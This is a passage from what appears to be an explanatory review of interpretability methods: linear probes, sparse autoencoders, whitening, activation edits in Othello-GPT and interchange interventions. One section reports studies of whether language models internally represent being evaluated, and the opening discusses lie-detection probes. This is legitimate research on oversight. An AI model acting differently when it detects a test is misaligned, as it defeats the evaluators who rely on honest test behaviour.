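The new probe is also trained on examples in which the model is instructed, for instance, to answer "No" to every question and is asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both "Yes" and "No" as answers and label "Yes" as true. Truth conflicts with compliance and with likelihood in these examples, so the probe's perfect scores for those two candidates are expected. Its score of 0.976 on the characters' answers is stronger evidence, because none of its training examples involved such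 characters. It scored at least 0.900 on both versions of the main dataset for all three models, which no earlier probe did, but it scored only 0.693 on Gemma 3 27B for one character, a British wizard.

Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by what the model says in its default role as an assistant, and they discarded questions the assistant got wrong. The assistant's usual answer therefore matches the facts throughout the main dataset, so the data cannot show which of these two candidates a probe follows.

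### Evaluation or format?

Testing a language model before release is less useful if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Researchers have therefore looked for evaluation awareness, a representation in the network of whether a prompt belongs to a test or to ordinary use. They usually train a probe to distinguish questions in benchmarks (standard test sets) from real conversations. But benchmark questions also have a distinctive format, such as four lettered options, so the probe may have found the format instead.

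Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested probes on all four combinations of the two candidates. Benchmark questions and ordinary conversations supplied the two usual combinations. For the third, a language model rewrote the conversations as benchmark questions. For the fourth, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning. The table shows how often probes on layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified each kind of prompt as evaluation.

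| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Openings of MuTual dialogues | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Conversations | Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Conversations rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

In the two cells where context and format disagree, the standard probe's output nearly always followed the format. Devbunova had matched the lengths of the prompts in the standard training data, so length doesn't explain this. Rewriting the conversations in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, which suggests that the probe responds to layout rather than style.

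The second probe's success is harder to interpret. Both deployment cells come from the same collection of conversations, and both evaluation cells come from other sources. The held-out prompts come from the same sources as the training data, so "evaluation" is aliased with "not from that collection" in both. A first line of dialogue also contains little to show that it belongs to a test, as Devbunova partly concedes by calling these prompts a proxy. The probe may have learned to recognize either the context or the topics and phrases typical of each source.

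A follow-up paper from June 2026, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026), used the same prompts on many more models. It first tested how well the models themselves could classify prompts. Much of their apparent skill came from the format. The best AUROC was 0.714 on ordinary transcripts but only 0.622 on Devbunova's crossed data, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491.

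Nayan and colleagues also tested probes on the crossed data, using ten Gemma models. The probes were trained on other pairs of prompts, so they couldn't rely on having learned the sources. They scored between 0.63 and 0.75 at each model's best layer, and between 0.46 and 0.60 when averaged over all layers. These scores suggest a much weaker signal for context than Devbunova's second probe did.

In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues rewrote prompts in ways that lowered Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's own accuracy from 0.575 to as low as 0.338. A probe trained on the original prompts still scored at least 0.98 on the rewritten ones. They conclude that the network represents context in a way that doesn't depend on format. But several of the rewrites only add text before or after the prompt. In the original data, the test prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions and the others are real requests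 from users. Added text doesn't remove that difference, so the probe could still be detecting it.

### Matching everything except the wording

Another way to control for format is to write pairs of prompts around the same task. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 such pairs, matched in style, length and topic, which differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or ordinary use. This rules out many candidates, but the probe could still be detecting the wording itself.

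In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much the wording matters. Noël paired each of six ways of announcing a test with each of six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and placed all 36 pairs of wordings around identical tasks. For each pair, Noël computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation under one wording from the mean under the other. Directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means identical), compared with only 0.37 for directions from different pairs.

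Within any one pair, "evaluation" can't be separated from the wording that announces it. Using more tasks doesn't help separate them, because every task carries the same wording. The similarity of 0.37 suggests that the directions share something, which could be the idea of a test, but that most of each direction is specific to its wording.

The choice can even reverse a conclusion. On four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the probe's score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another, although both pairs announced the test in the same words. Two published studies disagreed about whether evaluation awareness grows with model size, and both had results within the range Noël found. Testing a direction on prompts from other sources doesn't show which candidate it tracks if those sources differ in format. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format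 to Context with Model Scale* (2026), for example, compares math problems from the benchmark GSM8K with real conversations from WildChat, and a high score on that contrast alone could come from either candidate.

### What a new test can and cannot show about an old probe

Researchers can apply the original probe, without retraining, to data on which the candidates disagree, which shows what its output tracks. They can also train a new probe on that data, which shows what the activations contain. The new probe may use a different direction, so its success doesn't mean that the original probe had found the same variable.

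Jayabahu compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using 14 versions of the instruction to answer rivals falsely. In the first method, a new probe was trained on the ally trials of each version. These probes had AUROCs for the truth on rival trials ranging from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions had reversed the network's representation. In the second, a single probe was trained on a reference version and left unchanged, and it scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On one version the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986, although both were perfect on ally trials. The large differences between versions therefore came mainly from retraining the probe.

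An unchanged probe can also be misleading. When Jayabahu applied a probe trained on stated values to the task in which Gemma-2-9B had to infer them, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282. New probes trained on that task reached 1.000, so the information was there but the old direction didn't carry over.

Unfamiliar data can make a probe fail for reasons unrelated to the rival candidate. Von Klinski and colleagues' version with a shared prompt attributes words to the model that it would not have chosen, which might disturb its activations. As a check, they placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, so that the false answer was now the unnatural one. Did-You-Lie scored 0.991, up from 0.328 after the character's prompt. The average over all ten probes was 0.798, compared with 0.676 after the character's prompt and 0.778 with separate prompts. Unfamiliar answers alone therefore don't explain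 the failures.

The size of a drop in score also helps explain the drop. Scores often fall toward chance on unfamiliar data, while a probe that follows the rival candidate should score well below chance. Marks/Bürger Truth scored near chance on the main dataset, with 0.628 for separate prompts and 0.607 for a shared one. Reading the activations at the token that ends the model's answer, instead of at the last word of the statement, raised the scores to 0.900 and 0.898, so the low scores had come largely from the reading position.

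New test data can also introduce new correlates. The language model that rewrote Devbunova's conversations sometimes filled in the answers to its own questions. The standard probe classified 55% to 70% of the rewritten conversations as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers and 94% to 95% afterward, so the flaw had hidden part of the effect of format. In von Klinski and colleagues' likelihood dataset, the false answer is more likely because it earns points, so a probe that tracks reward would also fail on this dataset.

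Passing every test on the list doesn't rule out candidates that aren't on it. On Gemma 4 31B, Did-You-Lie scored 1.000 for both likelihood and persona belief, and 0.990 for compliance. But it scored 0.171 on the characters' answers with a shared prompt, and von Klinski and colleagues suspect a further correlate they have not yet identified.

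## Experiments in which researchers set the correlation

Nobody can list every variable that a probe on ordinary text might have found. Researchers can avoid this problem by building data in which they choose the variables and set how often those variables agree. They then know the right answer and can count a method's errors.

Researchers usually plant a correlation in the training data and remove it from the test data. In two of the image tasks in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), an irrelevant attribute matches the class label in 98% of the training images. The attribute and label are balanced in the 1,000 test images, so a classifier that uses only the attribute would score 98% in training and 50% in the test.

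### Science and positive sentiment

*From Isolation to Entanglement* applies this design to language models. The researchers used a grammar to generate 382,459 sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for example, is active, present tense, positive and about science. They then gave more weight to positive sentences about science to set the correlation between those two labels at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. In a second series, they correlated the past tense with the passive voice.

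If two yes-or-no variables are each true half the time and have a correlation of r, they disagree on (1 − r)/2 of the examples. That is 25% at a correlation of 0.5, 5% at 0.9 and 0% at 1.

The researchers kept the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, fixed and changed only the data used to train the probes, so any loss of accuracy comes from the probes and not from what the models encode. They tested each probe on 1,007 sentences with no planted correlation and measured how closely its output followed the true label.

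The probes' scores held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and fell sharply at 0.9 and above. In theory, a couple of examples on which two concepts differ are enough to separate them. But at a correlation of 0.9, learning from those examples would improve a probe's accuracy only slightly, because with balanced variables a sentiment probe that used only the domain would already be right 95% of the time.

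### Sparse autoencoders

Probes need labels, but the sparse autoencoders that found features such as "my king is pinned" in chess networks do not. Each one rewrites an activation a as a long list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. In the standard version,

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁) and â = W₂f + b₂,

where â is the rebuilt activation. Training minimizes the squared difference between a and â plus a penalty on the size of the numbers in f. Each number in f is a feature. A Top-K autoencoder has no penalty and simply keeps the k largest numbers. A shift autoencoder works on the difference between the activations for two inputs.

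In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, the probes beat every autoencoder by a wide margin until the correlation reached 0.9. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. When a probe could read only a limited number of features, its score generally leveled off at about ten.

The shift autoencoders performed about equally well at every correlation, even 1. This seems to conflict with the rule that no method can separate aliased variables from the data alone. But the researchers describe changing the mix of sentiments only for science, so the data may have included positive sentences about news or fantasy even at a correlation of 1. Those sentences would make it possible to distinguish positive sentiment from science.

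An autoencoder with too few features can combine correlated variables in a single feature. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from two known directions, u and v, and trained an autoencoder with one feature. When u and v occurred independently, the feature learned u alone. When v occurred only with u, and in 20% of the cases where u was present, the feature also included v, at about a quarter of the strength of u. The average activation when u is present is u + 0.2v, so a feature that can add only one vector has a lower reconstruction error if that vector includes some of v.

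If v was less likely when u was present, the feature included a negative amount of v. An autoencoder with two features recovered both directions correctly when u and v were merely correlated. In a real language model, the variables almost certainly outnumber the autoencoder's features, so Chanin and colleagues expect this mixing to be normal. They found signs of it in Gemma-2-2B at every autoencoder size they tried, up to 65,536 features.

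Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a much larger test with 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space. They know when each variable is present, so they can count how often an autoencoder feature misses it or responds without it. None of the five autoencoder designs they tested was perfect. The design that matched the known variables best reconstructed activations poorly, while another reconstructed them well without learning the variables. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right variables.

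These artificial activations satisfy the assumption built into autoencoders that every variable is stored as a direction. Designs that fail even on these activations are unlikely to work on a language model, and designs that succeed may not work on one either.

### Steering features that look separate

A feature that responds only to science might still change the sentiment of a model's output. To find out, the researchers behind *From Isolation to Entanglement* set one feature at a time to five times its highest value in the training data. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure how the log-odds of each concept changed. A feature's selectivity is

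|change in the intended value| / sum of |changes in the values of the other concepts|.

The four concepts have 11 possible values in total, such as "past tense" or "science", so the sum has seven to nine terms. A feature that changed every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. The table shows the average selectivity for autoencoders trained at correlations of 0.1 and 0.9.

| Autoencoder | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
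|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

All the averages are below 1, so the side effects usually added up to more than the intended effect. The planted correlation doesn't seem to be the main cause, because raising it lowered selectivity in only two of the six comparisons.

Interactions between features don't explain the side effects either. When the researchers steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. Effects can add up exactly even when one of the features affects more than one concept. For example, if one feature raises science by 2 and positive sentiment by 1, and another raises only positive sentiment, by 3, then steering both without any interaction raises science by 2 and positive sentiment by 4.

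The researchers had chosen each feature because it followed a concept in the input, but that doesn't determine how later layers use the feature. When they chose features by their estimated effect on the last-layer probes instead, the intended effects were larger but selectivity was slightly lower. Some side effects may also come from the size of the change, since five times a feature's highest value is far outside its normal range.

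### Probes trained on false positives

Researchers can also exploit correlations that already exist in their data. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) did this with ResNet50, an image classifier. To get a misleading probe for horses, they trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They ran it on further images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing horses. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from other images without horses.

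The second probe's training data contained no horses, so it had to rely on whatever the false positives had in common, such as grass or a fence. These features help predict a horse, but a horse can appear without them. Across 148 kinds of object, these false-positive probes identified the real object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for chance.

The ordinary and false-positive probes had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear together, had a similarity of only 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes also depend heavily on correlated features. However, the method itself produces some of this similarity. The researchers chose images that the ordinary probe scored highly, so a false-positive probe trained to recognize those images will tend to learn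 the same direction. That would happen even if the ordinary probe had found the network's own variable for horses and this variable sometimes responded to cows.

Changing the background gives more direct evidence. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues placed the objects in front of random backgrounds and tested several types of probe, though they did not report results for the false-positive probes. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%. Probes that had learned to mark the object's location started lower, at 63.3%, but fell only to 59.0%. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which may account for part of the drop, but the smaller drop for the probes that marked location suggests that the ordinary probes had relied on the background.

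A second measure is the share of a probe's positive evidence that comes from the object itself. It was 16% for the ordinary probes and 23% for those trained on locations. Probes for buildings often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene.

The third measure compares a probe's direction with the change in the activations when researchers alter the image without affecting the object. A score of 1 means the change doesn't affect the probe's output. Ordinary probes scored 0.989 for mirrored images and 0.938 for new backgrounds. In a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, a random direction would score above 0.99, so the background score is a stronger sign than its closeness to 1 suggests that the probes' output depends on the background.

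### A toy world of true and false statements

The experiments on sentences and images used networks that were already trained. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) instead built a correlation into a network's training data to find out why a language model would learn to represent truth at all. This is hard to study with ordinary text, because true and false statements may also differ in style, topic and frequency.

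The training examples have four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. One example could stand for "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Each subject has one correct attribute. Both attributes in an example are correct with probability p; otherwise, both are random. The first attribute shows whether to trust the second, though no word or style marks an example as false.

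A network that knows all the correct attributes can therefore predict the second one better if it also keeps track of whether the first was correct. With very many possible attributes, this reduces its average loss by

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The gain is one bit when half the examples are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The main experiment used 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99% of examples were true. A transformer with a single attention layer memorized the correct attributes within 1,000 batches. At that stage it predicted the correct second attribute even when the first was wrong. A linear probe could not distinguish true examples from false ones until about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the network began to assign a lower probability to the correct second attribute when the first was wrong.

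The linear code depends on a normalization step, which divides each activation by its length. The network learned vectors for a subject and its correct attribute that roughly cancel when added. Suppose each activation is the sum of these two vectors and a fixed vector of length 1. In a true example, the subject and attribute vectors cancel, leaving the fixed vector. In a false example, they add up to a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the fixed one. The direction of that vector depends on the words, so the false examples surround the true ones and no linear probe can separate them before normalization. Normalization leaves the fixed part at length 1 in true examples but shrinks it to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 in false ones, so a linear probe can then read truth from the fixed part.

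The experiment rules out style as an explanation, but not how often a subject and attribute appear together. In the main setup, a subject appears with its correct attribute 99% of the time and with any particular wrong one about 0.002% of the time. "True" therefore means the same as "the usual pairing", and the network could not have learned one without the other. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this by defining truth in their toy world as the attribute that is frequent for a subject.

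### Whitening

If a probe has learned a planted correlation, one remedy is to change what determines which variable it relies on when several predict the label about equally well. Suppose one coordinate of the activations has a standard deviation of 5 and another has a standard deviation of 1. For a change of one standard deviation to move the probe's output by 1, the probe needs a weight of 0.2 on the first coordinate or 1 on the second. A penalty on squared weights is then 0.04 for the first and 1 for the second, so the probe will rely more on the first, even if that coordinate encodes the irrelevant variable.

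Whitening removes this preference. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, first subtract the mean from the activations. They then rotate them so that the new coordinates are uncorrelated, and finally divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. In symbols,

z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ(x − m),

where m is the mean, the columns of U are the new axes and Λ holds the variance along each axis. Rescaling the original coordinates without rotating them would leave their correlations in place.

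In a synthetic test, an irrelevant variable agreed with the label in 90% of the training data and had five times the scale of the relevant variable. An ordinary probe relied heavily on the irrelevant variable and used random noise to fit the exceptions. When there were fewer noise dimensions than training examples, whitening made the probe almost perfectly accurate on test data where the irrelevant variable agreed with the label only half the time. For larger numbers of noise dimensions, Holstege and colleagues derive the weights that the whitened probe approaches. With their settings, the relevant variable contributes about 0.97 to the output and the irrelevant one about 0.02.

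They then tried three standard benchmarks and looked at the group of examples on which each probe did worst:

| Benchmark | Label | Correlated variable | Effect of whitening on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | +13.5 points |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | Significant gain |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences are related | Negation words | No significant change |

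Whitening helps only if the irrelevant variable has the larger variance. If the relevant variable does, whitening removes the probe's bias toward it, which was helping. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not have the larger variance, and they may also be useful for the task.

Whitening can also fail when the number of dimensions is close to the number of training examples. Some directions then have almost no variance in the sample, and dividing by their standard deviations amplifies noise. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting the estimated variances first. Adding whitening to other methods for handling correlated variables often made no significant difference, and in one case it lowered accuracy on the worst group by 0.8 points.

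Whitening cannot separate aliased variables. In the earlier example, a network stores ownership as M and color as C/2, and Black is always to move. The two coordinates always rise and fall together, so the data vary along only one direction. Whitening rescales that direction, but the probe still computes a multiple of M + C/4. A linear probe on whitened activations is also a linear probe on the original ones, so whitening can't help it read an exclusive-or.

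### From planted correlations to natural text

Setting the correlation between two variables doesn't control the variables that nobody thought to vary. The grammar that generates the sentences about science uses fixed lists of words to express positive sentiment, and the test sentences come from the same grammar. A probe for positive sentiment could therefore do well by recognizing words such as "brilliant" and "remarkable". The researchers could vary the vocabulary too, but natural text always has another variable that the probe might be detecting. The encoding probes of Shen and colleagues have the same limit.

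It is also uncertain whether natural text contains the correlation that a toy world assumes. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for clusters of false statements in 2,913 news articles. Two events from the same article were both labeled as certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels describe whether an article presents an event as having happened, so "No one was injured" makes the injury a false event even if the sentence is true. The result shows that events reported as not having happened cluster in the same articles, which is weaker evidence that false statements do.

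Ravfogel and colleagues found that the language model Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer 4.55 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. The model may have inferred that the text was unreliable, as their toy network did, or it may have continued a pattern of unusual answers. A language model could also learn to rely on other clues in ordinary text, such as style and topic, whereas the toy network could use only truth.

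## Interventions that make the candidates predict different outputs

An intervention can test whether a network uses a variable. It can also distinguish between two candidate variables if they predict different outputs after the change. The first edits of Othello-GPT could not distinguish color from ownership, because both predicted the same outputs.

### Editing a single disc

Li and colleagues used their nonlinear color probe to edit the network's activations. To turn a white disc on E6 black, for example, they took the probe's loss L for a board with a black disc there and moved the activation x in the direction that lowers this loss fastest:

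x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where α sets the size of the step. They repeated the step several times. They edited only the activations at the latest move, but did so in five layers, because later layers still receive information from before the edit. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back, and the new color lasted only after further edits.

Each test case consisted of an unfinished game, a square and a new state for that square. The test compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N most probable moves. Illegal moves on the network's list and legal moves missing from it both counted as errors. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. Both lists have N moves, so every illegal move takes the place of a legal one and errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at least 94% of cases had no errors.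 On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game can produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

Nanda and colleagues ran the same kind of test with a simpler edit. They took the vector v that their linear probe had learned for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" on the chosen square and added a multiple of it to the residual stream:

x′ = x + αv.

The table gives the average number of errors per case.

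| Change to the board | No edit | Edit through the nonlinear color probe | Fixed ownership vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Flipping a disc worked about equally well with either method, so its success doesn't favor one encoding over the other. With the turn fixed, a disc that changes color also changes owner, so both encodings predict the same legal moves. Erasing a disc doesn't distinguish them either, because "empty" means the same thing in both.

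An edit through a color probe can succeed even on a network that stores no color coordinate. Suppose the network stores a disc's ownership M and the player to move P, as in the earlier algebra, and the probe scores "white" as |M − P|. When Black is to move, a white disc has M = −1 and P = +1. If P stays fixed, lowering the score raises M, which makes the disc "mine" and therefore black. When White is to move, a white disc has M = +1 and P = −1, so lowering the score lowers M, which makes the disc "theirs" and again black. The gradient of the score depends on the current activation, so an edit toward black can raise M on one turn and lower it on the next.

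### One vector for both players

A fixed vector pushes in the same direction whoever is to move. If it pushes a color coordinate toward black, it makes the disc "mine" when Black is to move and "theirs" when White is. If it pushes an ownership coordinate toward "mine", it makes the disc "mine" on every turn. Nanda and colleagues used the same "mine" vector for both players. If that vector had acted on color, it would have worked on one player's turns and pushed the wrong way on the other's.

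This argument needs test positions from both players' turns, and neither team describes how the 1,000 positions divide between odd and even moves. However, if the vector acted on color, the error would stay near 2.72 on one player's turns. The overall average could then be 0.10 only if those turns made up at most 0.10 / 2.72, or about 4%, of the cases. If the positions came from random points in the games, the share would be about 50%. The result is therefore good evidence that the vector acts on ownership, and separate error counts for odd and even moves would confirm it.

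Nanda and colleagues also found a vector for "flipped". A linear probe identified which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 97% at the best layer. The researchers then picked one of these discs at random, subtracted the vector, and checked whether the network's predictions fit a board on which that disc had not flipped. The edit reduced the average error by 71%, from 1.686 to 0.486. The ownership vector achieved a 96% reduction.

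The "flipped" vector may work partly because it resembles the one for "theirs". A disc that has just flipped belongs to the player who has just moved, so it is "theirs" for the next player unless that player has to forfeit, and turning it back makes it "mine". The experiment shows that the vector affects the predictions, but the network might not use "flipped" as a variable separate from ownership. The vector has the same effect after Black's moves and after White's, as expected if the network describes discs relative to the player to move.

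### Which layers respond to an edit

How well an edit works depends on where researchers make it. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers remains in the residual stream, or that later layers partly undo the edit.

Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time. For two possible next moves in the same game, they changed the activations after one move so that a linear ownership probe would output the board produced by the other move. They measured how closely the network's output matched its normal output after that other move, averaged over 50 games. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no visible effect in the last two layers, although ownership probes there were 99.5% accurate.

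The failure of edits in the deepest layers shows only that the last layers no longer depend on this coordinate for their predictions. The network may still use ownership in earlier layers. Li and colleagues point out that after such a late edit, too little computation remains to work out the new legal moves. In a network with a single layer, the edits failed altogether, even though a probe could read ownership there.

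Late in the game, Othello-GPT often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that it also has a shortcut. But when Nanda and colleagues edited positions after move 30, the average error fell from 1.988 to 0.112. The network therefore still uses the board, whether or not it also uses a shortcut.

Comparing the directions of two probes' vectors is an unreliable way to tell whether the vectors have the same effect on a network. Chawla and colleagues trained networks on more than one version of Othello, then edited the networks' representations of positions in one version with a vector from a probe trained on another. The probes for the classic game and a variant called DelFlank had only moderately similar vectors, but the classic vector worked about as well on DelFlank boards as DelFlank's own vector.

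### A test that separates color from ownership

If an edit leaves the legal moves unchanged, a network that ignores it will pass the test. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* therefore uses only edits toward boards with different legal moves. It tries combinations of edit strengths from 0.25 to 2.5 on every test position, so a success shows that some combination works for that position, not that one combination works for all of them. Even when the legal moves change, this test doesn't separate color from ownership, because both describe the same target board.

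A sharper test copies a value from a position where one player is to move into a position where the other is. Suppose a researcher has found a direction u for the square E5 but doesn't know which variable it encodes. The source is the position after Black opens at F5 and White replies at D6. Black is to move, and the disc on E5 is black. The base is the position after Black plays C4, White C3 and Black D3. Here White is to move, and the disc on E5 is white. The researcher replaces the base's coordinate along u with the source's:

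x′ = x_base + (u·x_source − u·x_base) u.

If u encodes color, this copies "black" and turns the disc on E5 black. White can then also play F6, because black discs on E5 and D4 would lie between F6 and the white disc on C3. If u encodes ownership, the value is "mine" in both positions and copying it changes nothing.

One base is not enough, because intervening on a direction that the network ignores would also leave the output unchanged. The second row of the table keeps the same source and adds a base for which the ownership hypothesis predicts a change in the output and the color hypothesis doesn't.

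| Base, with White to move | Disc on E5 | Legal moves before copying | If u encodes color | If u encodes ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After C4, C3, D3 | white | C5, E3 | C5, E3, F6 | C5, E3 |
| After F5 | black | D6, F4, F6 | D6, F4, F6 | C5, D6, E3, F4, G5 |

If it were also Black's turn in the bases, the two candidates would always predict the same moves. The example is hypothetical, since no study appears to have run this test on Othello-GPT. A real experiment would need many pairs of positions and would probably have to copy the coordinate in several layers.

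### Interchange interventions and alignment search

Researchers call this kind of copying an interchange intervention. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) use it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. They replace a variable in the algorithm with its value on the source input and note the algorithm's new output. They then replace part of the network's activation with its value on the same source input and check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the two outputs match.

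One advantage of copying a value over adding a vector is that the network produced the copied value on a real input. A researcher who adds a vector has to choose its strength, and the result may lie outside the network's normal range.

The difficulty is knowing which part of the activation to copy. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that computes "A and B", where each input is 0 or 1. It has two neurons,

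h₁ = 0.94A − 0.34B and h₂ = 0.34A + 0.94B,

and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Take a base with A = 0 and B = 1 and a source with A = 1 and B = 1. In the algorithm, copying A from the source makes the answer "true". In the network, copying the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". The value of A is spread over both neurons. Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates equal to A and B, and copying the first of these does make the answer "true".

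Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. It rotates the activations of the base and the source, copies the first k coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation so that the network's output agrees more often with the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. The rotation is the alignment map, which translates activations into the algorithm's variables (other researchers also allow nonlinear maps). Unlike probe training, which rewards any direction that predicts a variable, alignment search rewards only directions that change the output as the variable should.

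Geiger and colleagues used the method to compare rival variables. They trained a network to take four objects, w, x, y and z, and decide whether the pairs (w, x) and (y, z) are alike, meaning that both contain equal objects or both contain different ones. The network might first compute whether w = x, or it might carry the identity of w forward and make all the comparisons at the end. Alignment search reached 99% accuracy for "w = x" in the first layer, but never exceeded 55% for the identity of w in any layer, with chance at about 50%. The researchers also searched the part that carried "w = x" for a smaller part that carried w, and reached only 51%. The network therefore computes whether w = x.

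In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained the language model BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". Alignment search found a part of layer 9 that carried the relation between the two words ("taxi" implies "car") with 100% accuracy. But a smaller part inside it carried the identity of the first word with up to 98% accuracy. They conclude that the larger part represented the identities of the two words, not the relation itself. Copying both identities also copies the relation between them, so the perfect score could not show which of these the model represented.

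Alignment search can also find apparent structure in an untrained network. It scored no better than chance on small untrained networks, but it scored above chance when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A high score on a large network is therefore more convincing if the same search does no better than chance on an untrained network of the same size.

### Answer position and answer letter

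The *MIB* benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes a test with the same structure as the Othello example. Language models answered multiple-choice questions such as what color a brown box is. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the correct answer in the list, then looks up the letter at that position. A component that changes the model's answer could carry either the position or the letter.

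The source question separates position from letter by using different option letters and putting the correct answer at a different position. Suppose the base question's options are A, B, C and D, with D correct, and the source question's are P, Q, R and S, with Q correct. The model should answer B, the second letter in the base, if the intervention copies the position, and Q if it copies the letter. If the component does nothing, the answer stays D.

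The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy of alignment search at the best layer.

| Model | Answer position | Answer letter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 93% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 91% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 100% | 95% |

These averages also include pairs that differ only in position or only in letters. When only the position differs, both candidates predict the source's letter, so these pairs can't distinguish them. If the three kinds of pair count equally, a component that carries the letter would score about 33% as a component for the position. Scores above 90% are far higher than that, so the models represent the position separately from the letter.

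### Separating facts about a city

Facts about the real world are harder to separate because many of them depend on one another. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether researchers can change one fact about a city in the language model Llama2-7B without changing the rest. The facts are the city's country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The benchmark also covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

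Suppose a component of the activations seems to encode the continent a city is in. The base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". Copying the component from source to base should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". But the same change would occur if the component encoded the country, because Japan is in Asia. Researchers can test for this by copying the component into the prompt "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French" if the component encodes only the continent, so a change to "Japanese" would show that it encodes more.

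Two scores measure these effects. Cause is how often the target attribute changes to the source's value, and Iso is how often the other attributes keep their original values. The overall score is

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso).

An edit that does nothing scores about 50%, because it never changes the target but leaves everything else alone. The table gives the average over all five kinds of entity. The researchers tested each method both on entities absent from its training data and on new wordings of the prompts.

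| What the method copies | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Selected principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Directions that a linear probe relies on | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Neurons selected by their effect on the output | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| The same, with training to keep other attributes fixed | 53.7% | 53.9% |
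| Directions found by alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| The same, with training to keep other attributes fixed | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Several methods score below 50%, which on this measure is worse than not intervening. The four methods that learn from the effects of interventions score highest on new entities. Methods that choose components by how well those components predict an attribute do worse, presumably because a component can predict an attribute even if later layers don't read it.

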